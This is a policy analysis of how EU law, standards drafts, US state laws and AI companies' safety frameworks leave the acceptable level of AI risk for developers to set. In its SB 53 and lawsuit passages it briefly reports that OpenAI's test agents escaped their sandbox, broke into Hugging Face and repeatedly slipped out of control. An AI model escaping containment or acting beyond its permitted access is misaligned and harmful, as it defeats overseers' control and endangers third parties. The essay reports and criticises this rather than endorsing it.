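The Commission took "as far as possible" from EU law on medical devices, where the phrase had already caused problems. The current medical device regulation defines it to mean that manufacturers must reduce risk as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a surgical tool that cuts with electric current becomes safer at lower power, but below a certain level it stops working, so its maker doesn't have to go that low. The Commission's AI proposal copied the phrase without the definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino inferred that the Commission intended a narrow reading, under which the cost of reducing a risk would not count.

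The Commission had insisted on that reading before. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk, used to treat "as far as possible" as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test, which takes cost into account. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

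The notified bodies that certified devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that some consultants told clients to conceal their cost calculations, and quote advice in a trade magazine that a company that wanted to consider economic impact should "create a separate document for that purpose".

This is weak evidence of concealment. It shows what one publication advised, and a separate file for business risks could be ordinary bookkeeping. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite no survey of what manufacturers did, but their reasoning is stronger than the example. Designers can almost always add one more check, so any company that sells a device stopped adding checks at some point, and cost probably influenced when. If the rule forbids a company to mention cost, an inspector will see some other reason in the file and can't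 test the real one.

In practice, companies demonstrate that they have reduced risk as far as possible by showing that their safeguards match the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI and objected that the term is close to circular, because it seems to mean whatever good companies currently do. They cited Google, which in early 2023 decided to "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If the practice of leading companies defines the state of the art, competition between them can lower it. The draft standard doesn't remove this worry, because it defines the state of the art partly as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology".

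Fraser and Bello y Villarino did see some merit in the strict phrase. It signals that regulators won't tolerate reckless companies, and it may discourage a provider from choosing the cheaper option whenever it is in doubt.

### Whether cost counts

To compare the tests, suppose a triage model handles 100,000 urgent patients a year and misses 200 of them. An extra check of vital signs would cost €200,000 a year and prevent 50 misses, at €4,000 each. A second, independently built model would cost €20 million a year and prevent 10 more, at €2 million each.

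If cost is irrelevant, "as far as possible" requires both measures, which leaves 140 misses. "As low as reasonably practicable" requires the first measure, and the second too unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided. That depends on how badly a typical missed patient suffers. Without the second measure, 150 misses remain. The Act's phrase, "as far as technically feasible", doesn't mention cost, so on a plain reading it also requires both measures.

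None of these tests settles whether 140 or 150 misses is acceptable. They determine when a provider may stop making improvements, and a system can reach that point while it is still too dangerous to use. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argue that a company can reduce a risk as far as is feasible and still leave a risk that is intolerable relative to the benefits. A full test therefore needs both a rule for when to stop and an upper limit on risk, and the Act sets out only the first in any detail.

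Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the law to let providers weigh costs openly. They drew on negligence law, where courts consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but few people would want one. Expensive safeguards can also keep a beneficial system out of use, which harms the people it would have helped. As a compromise, they suggested requiring providers to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard favours caution because a company must adopt a safeguard even when its cost somewhat exceeds its benefit, and for greater risks some regulators require safeguards whose cost exceeds the benefit by a wider margin. They thought this suited AI, where some of the gravest harms are unlikely.

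They considered "as far as technically feasible" workable only if other references to reasonableness qualified it. The negotiators removed two of the most helpful of these references, "reasonably judged" and a proposal to weigh risk measures against a system's potential benefits. A provider that wants to refuse the €20 million model can still argue that the Act asks only for "appropriate" measures, but its case is weaker than it would have been under the Parliament's text.

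Teichmann is more confident, reading Article 9(5) as a version of the British test "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. He relies partly on recital 64 in the Act's preamble, which calls for measures that are proportionate as well as effective. This reading would give providers a rule they can follow, and proportionality is a general principle of EU law. But a recital can't override an article, and "grossly disproportionate" appears nowhere in Article 9. Teichmann also equates the British test with "as far as possible", which the Act still uses in Article 15 for systems that keep learning after sale. The Commission rejected that equation for medical devices. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules, a cautious provider should assume that cost alone may not excuse it from reducing risk further.

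In Teichmann's account, the duty becomes stricter in one respect as techniques improve, because a risk that was acceptable only while nobody could reduce it stops being acceptable. For example, a provider whose recruitment tool is still slightly biased after every available correction would have to remove the bias once a method for doing so became established.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that weighing costs openly also has a weakness. Somebody has to put a value on a missed patient or a wrongly rejected applicant, and a company that pays for the safeguards has an interest in setting that value low. In 2000 the Commission itself called judging acceptable risk for society "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore asked for guidance from regulators and a role for the people affected, and considered cost-benefit reasoning insufficient without these.

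### The draft standard and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general, and the legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write them. A standard becomes harmonised once the EU's Official Journal cites it. Authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

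Like ISO 14971, the draft standard for Article 9 (prEN 18228) requires objective criteria for acceptability but sets no risk levels. The legislators left the level open, and the committee that was supposed to make their requirement concrete has left that decision to the provider.

If the Official Journal cites the draft in its present form, a company that accepts 1 missed patient in 1,000 and a company that accepts 5 in 1,000 could both claim the presumption of conformity, provided each had set its criteria as the standard requires. An authority could still investigate the second company, but it would be challenging a provider that had followed a method the EU recognises.

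ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation, described the draft in February as setting out methods for checking that safeguards achieve "an acceptable level of risk". Workers could easily misread this as meaning that the standard sets the level, when it gives companies a procedure for setting their own.

Clause 4.2.2, under management responsibilities, covers a policy for establishing the acceptability criteria. Clause 4.4 covers the criteria themselves, with general requirements, a process for setting and updating criteria for residual risk, and a separate process for the overall residual risk. These two processes match the two judgements in Article 9(5). ISO 14971 has a similar sequence, in which senior managers adopt a policy and staff then derive criteria for each device. Such a sequence can stop an engineer with a deadline from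 choosing the limit alone, but managers can still choose a lax one and, because the clause provides for updating, may change it later.

Annex D has a page of guidance on objective evidence for the criteria. CEN-CENELEC defines objective evidence as data that support "the existence or verity of something". Such data, which can come from observation, measurement or tests, can show how many patients a model misses, but not how many misses a company ought to accept. "Objective" can sensibly mean that two assessors who apply the criteria to the same results will reach the same answer.

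The draft also keeps Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, so a provider has to write down society's current values on society's behalf. A note in the draft recommends consultation when providers define their criteria, which could help them do this. The draft recognises "proxies", such as advocacy groups, independent experts and ombudspersons, who can represent people likely to be affected. But it defines consultation as seeking views before a decision, which leaves the decision to the provider.

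### Why rights resist a number

Traditional product safety deals with injuries, which people can count. Article 9 adds fundamental rights, and the draft standard treats interference with a right as a form of harm. Its Annex C gives about five pages of guidance on how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for when an interference is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC labels the annex "informative", so a provider could depart from it and still claim to follow the standard.

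For some rights, accepting any rate of violations is wrong in principle. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which can be lawfully limited under certain conditions. The ban on torture and degrading treatment is absolute. A border agency could not adopt a criterion under which its AI system may contribute to degrading treatment of 1 migrant in 100,000. The agency also can't prove that the probability is zero, so in practice it has to try to prevent every case and treat any that occurs as a violation.

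Counting interferences with a qualified right such as privacy is a poor way to judge whether they are acceptable. Under EU law, a limitation must have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A police force might lawfully search 1,000 phones with a judge's approval but break the law by searching one without it. A limit of 10 searches a month would block most of the lawful searches and still allow the unlawful one.

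Severity is hard to measure too. Under the draft, reading another person's private data without consent is an interference even if it causes no loss or injury. People under covert surveillance may never find out, so complaints don't reliably show how often it happens. The draft notes that its definition of severity doesn't imply a numerical measure.

Averages can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 7% of suitable applicants, half of whom are women. The rate could be 7% for both sexes, or 4% for men and 10% for women. The tool is equally inaccurate overall in both cases, but in the second it may also discriminate unlawfully. Teichmann finds no numerical threshold in the Act for how much bias could count as an acceptable residual risk, but expects authorities to treat systematic discrimination as unacceptable because it conflicts with equality law.

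A company can still decide before testing that any gap above 2 percentage points, such as the one between 4% and 10%, will stop the release until lawyers and engineers have explained it. This threshold can trigger a review, but it can't settle whether a gap is lawful, because a court may find a smaller gap unlawful or a larger one justified. That is a good reason for the committee not to have written one limit for all rights, but a much weaker reason for leaving out limits on physical harm, such as missed heart attacks, where rates are meaningful and systems with the same purpose can be compared.

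### Status and dates

During the public enquiry on prEN 18228, national standards bodies ran their own comment periods. SFS (2026), the Finnish body, collected comments until 9 July, and the German comment period on CEN-CENELEC's draft ended on 11 November. No result had appeared by early December. A standards catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard under the accelerated procedure can skip the final vote if the enquiry is successful. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, so those who objected to the missing risk levels may have to wait longer for an answer. If prEN 18228 takes this route, the first edition will probably leave the level of acceptable risk to providers, even if many commenters asked for something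 else.

Critics have called the process closed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino noted that people from the technology industry dominate standards bodies, which have little experience with human rights, and that civil society groups often lack the money and status to take part. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records a complaint about the Commission's oversight of the AI standards from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for improvements on 27 November 2026. Readers must also pay for the draft, and the German edition starts at €173.40.

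So far the Official Journal has cited one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The standard on risk management is still to come.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards are missing. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including triage and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. No provider has yet had to comply with Article 9, so no authority or court has had reason to decide what "judged to be acceptable" requires.

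If prEN 18228 appears on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it, minus the time it takes to be cited in the Official Journal. The Commission can issue common specifications if the standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights, and these could in principle include limits that the committee left out. Without a cited standard or common specifications, most providers will judge their residual risk using only the text of Article 9, and providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to review the result.

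## Laws and codes that require developers to write their own thresholds

A hospital that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 writes risk criteria voluntarily, but the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models have less choice. In 2024, many of them promised governments that they would state which risks they would find intolerable, and the EU and three US states have since created legal duties based on the same idea. A developer can now break the law by not publishing thresholds, but it still decides where to set them.

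### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of policy documents, committed each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could express the thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other ways. If no safeguards could keep the risk below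 the threshold, the company undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

NIST asks organizations to document their risk tolerance but sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should see it. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach if it explained the change publicly.

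By late 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise says that eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the commitment.

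Some companies published frameworks without stating a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that risk thresholds in the frameworks are often implicit, so a reader has to infer them from what a company does when a model becomes more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

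In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* by the public broadcaster KQED. The Seoul text lets approaches evolve, so it is hard to say whether the companies violated it.

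The UK government announced that 27 nations at the summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. More than two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds still differed substantially in scope, precision and even which risks they covered.

### Commitment 4 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. This means the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model poses it if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online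 edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

Commitment 4 deals with acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, the provider describes and justifies how it will decide whether the risks from its model are acceptable. For each systemic risk it has to define tiers that

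- use model capabilities, to which it may add the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures;
- are measurable; and
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The provider may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable.

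For biological weapons, a provider might write three tiers. A tier 1 model can answer textbook questions, a tier 2 model can help a novice with single steps, and a tier 3 model can guide a novice through the whole process. If the provider's current model is at tier 2, tier 3 meets the requirement to include a tier the model hasn't reached. If next year's model reaches tier 3, the provider has to add a tier 4. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. But Measure 4.1 doesn't require it to treat any tier as off limits, whereas the Seoul companies promised to identify risks they would find intolerable.

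The provider also has to leave a safety margin. A provider that would otherwise add safeguards once a model completes 60% of a set of dangerous test tasks might add them at 50%, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. The margin has to allow for such errors, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set its size.

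Measure 4.2 lets the provider go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

None of this requires a numerical estimate of risk. Under another measure, the provider is asked to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. The code's example of a quantitative estimate contains only the placeholders "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage", and gives no limit.

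The code's nearest thing to a fixed benchmark is an appendix on "safe reference models". A model can qualify if it was on the market before the code was published, and the company knows enough about it and has no good reason to doubt its safety. A new model that is similarly safe or safer is exempt from some duties, such as publishing a summary report. This makes the risk from some existing models a working standard, but it doesn't help developers judge a model more dangerous than its predecessors, where a limit matters most.

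### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives far more information than the public. A signatory must give the Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time of release. In the report, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe whether outsiders influenced the decision. If the Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must still provide an interim version with the justification by the time of release. The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

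The code doesn't require the Office's approval before release, so the Office has to rely on the Commission's powers under the AI Act. The Commission can request information and access to the model, evaluate it, and demand safeguards if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement could begin, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

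If the Office wanted to reject a threshold simply because it is too lax, its best grounds would be two terms in the code. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which means going beyond best practice, and best practice means whatever providers of such models accept as best. The Office could use this wording against a careless company whose competitors are stricter, but the wording would be much less useful if all of them were careless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had the same worry about the high-risk rules. However, the code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours the Office in doubtful cases.

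### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US state law to require the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

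Legislators in California and New York did set the size of the harm. Under both laws, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, a risk is catastrophic if it could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

California's legislators set no maximum probability for such a catastrophe. They left that limit, *L* in the hospitals' rule *r* ≤ *L*, to the developer. The word "material" excludes remote possibilities from the definition, but it only determines which risks the framework has to discuss. A developer may discuss a material risk and then accept it.

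SB 53 is more specific about procedure. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state an assessment of the risk from its own use of its models every three months, though it can specify another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The other two laws have their own deadlines and checks, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

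| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Acceptable likelihood of catastrophe | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

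A law can also set its severity threshold too high to catch early warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

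There is a serious case for regulating procedure first. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave the public to suffer serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. The policy writer Dean Ball says the lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Both arguments support leaving the methods to developers for now, but they are weaker reasons for letting developers set *L*, because knowing how a model works doesn't determine how large a chance of mass deaths the public should bear.

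### A lax criterion, honestly applied

Suppose a developer publishes a criterion that it will release a model if it estimates at most a 10% chance that the model will materially contribute, within a year, to an incident that kills more than 50 people. It tests its next model carefully, estimates a 4% chance, and releases it. Few people outside the company would accept that decision. The expected toll for the year would be about 2 deaths if the incident killed 51 people, the fewest the criterion covers, and 4,000 if it killed 100,000.

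The developer called a risk above 10% intolerable and kept the risk below that threshold. It has kept its Seoul promise if it also explained the threshold, gave examples and consulted its government where appropriate.

The developer has broken a rule of the EU code but could easily fix the breach. The code requires tiers to be defined by capabilities, and this criterion uses only an estimate of risk. The developer could add a tier such as "guides a novice through every step of making a known pathogen", with a measurable test and a higher tier that the model hasn't reached. It could present the gap between 4% and 10% as its safety margin. It would then have to justify how the criterion ensures that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office would have good grounds to object that 10% is neither appropriate nor state of the art. The Commission could also rely on the Act's duty to mitigate systemic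 risk, which also binds developers that haven't signed the code. In either case, the Commission would have to defend a limit below 10%, and neither the code nor the Act contains one.

In California, the developer has probably not violated SB 53, because it wrote a framework, published it, followed it and told the truth about it. Anterola and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, but SB 53 does this through the framework, in which the developer itself says when mitigation is sufficient. It would be in more trouble if it had advertised its model as safe, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

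The RAISE Act will probably lead to the same result in New York from January 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. If the auditor compares the developer's conduct with its framework, the audit will confirm only that a 4% risk is below the developer's own 10% threshold.

| Instrument | Has the developer broken a rule? | Best ground for an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | Poor explanation of the threshold |
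| EU code | Yes in form, and arguably in substance | Tiers not "appropriate", framework not "state-of-the-art" |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Misleading statements about the risk |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, once in force | Failure to follow the framework |
| SB 315 | Probably not, once in force | An auditor's finding that practice and framework differ |

A stricter developer might publish a limit of 0.1%, estimate a risk of 0.5% for its model, and release it anyway. Its model would be eight times less likely to cause a catastrophe than the lax developer's, yet only the stricter developer would have violated SB 53. A law that requires companies to follow their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write looser ones.

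There is some evidence that this happens. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, reports that Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53 just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, the document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed policy remained voluntary. This is one critic's account of one company, and it can't show what Anthropic would have written without the law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

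Vague wording also protects a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model misbehaving, which the company didn't appear to have in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

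Even a proven violation may cost little. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion.

### Outside limits on the developer's choice

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. The bill set no numerical limit, but a court could have considered whether, for example, an estimated 4% risk was unreasonable, and the developer couldn't have defended the release merely by citing its own limit of 10%. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. His objection was more about the bill's scope than about who should set the limit.

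Older laws may still provide a similar check. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Both charges depend on what the company had said. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. A developer with a lax criterion could rebut the charge of breaking its own policies by showing that it had followed them. That defence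 would not answer a nuisance claim, because the court has to judge the danger itself.

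## Capability thresholds and marginal risk in AI companies' safety policies

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code hold a developer largely to a safety policy that it wrote itself. The developer decides what the policy's limits measure and how strict they are. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose capability thresholds, which don't specify how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be once the safeguards are in place.

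### From capability to risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's definition of a catastrophe sets a much lower threshold.

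Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make a known pathogen. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

OpenAI staff test what a model can do and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff identify the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and test how well the safeguards work. The group then advises whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

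That advice replaces the hospitals' comparison between residual risk *r* and limit *L*. The framework calls for staff to assess the residual risk, but it sets no limit *L* and doesn't require a probability.

The omission matters because two models with the same capabilities can pose very different risks, depending on their safeguards. Suppose a model has crossed the capability threshold, and 20 groups a year try to use it to make a biological weapon. Its help would raise each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If safeguards stop 95% of the groups, one group a year gets the help, and the model adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If they stop 99%, it adds about 0.18 points. A developer with a limit of 0.5 points would release the model only in the second case, but a developer that requires only strong safeguards could release it in both.

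It makes sense for developers to start from capabilities, because they can test whether a model solves a laboratory problem but can't count the people who will try to misuse it. Still, a developer that calls its safeguards sufficient has made some assumption about those people, and a capability threshold lets it leave that assumption unstated. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly says of the safeguards against misuse that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

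### How Anthropic gave up its absolute limit

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

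Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, the hardest part of the promise, largely undefined. It hoped to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

The early revisions were small. According to Anthropic's public history of them (Anthropic, 2026), in 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it relaxed the standard in the same month that the company first activated ASL-3 safeguards.

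Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available.
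- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. US policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and calls it "currently not possible".

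Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, adds an argument about collective action. In the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

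The argument is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgement that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it and that its work at the frontier prevents more harm than it causes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing both. The argument also supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept its absolute limit and added an exception for when a competitor went ahead without safeguards.

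Such an exception wouldn't have solved the problem of safeguards that one company can't achieve alone. Under the old policy, an impossible requirement could have meant an indefinite pause. Anthropic treats that as a flaw, but someone who valued the original promise could reply that it was meant to make the company stop when it couldn't achieve safety.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to be a living document. That explains why the company was free to change the text, but the people who relied on the promises still bore the consequences, and they have reason to give the next promise less weight.

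### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. For each dangerous capability, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plan nearly matches its recommendation for developers, because it expects to meet that recommendation itself. The two diverge for models that automate AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI research appears to be doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic then recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models would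 not make a catastrophe much easier to cause, even for malicious employees with full access or users backed by the most capable states. Its own plan is to finish ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. A company can do all of this without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

Anthropic now makes the main decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The report also includes a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether, and if so why, the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company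 to its public mission.

Weighing risks against benefits is a reasonable way to decide, and it resembles what the emergency doctors did with missed heart attacks, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. If Anthropic came to believe that its next model would do twice as much good, it could justify accepting twice the risk under the same policy.

Anthropic's risk reports explain the company's reasoning more fully than the size of the risk. Anthropic says in its version history that the reports "quantify risk", but it gives its ratings in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, says that the rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", while the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but was held less confidently. One reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

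The evidence behind a rating can also be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the first report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because its model couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. Since the model had reached the top of most automated tests, Anthropic based this finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

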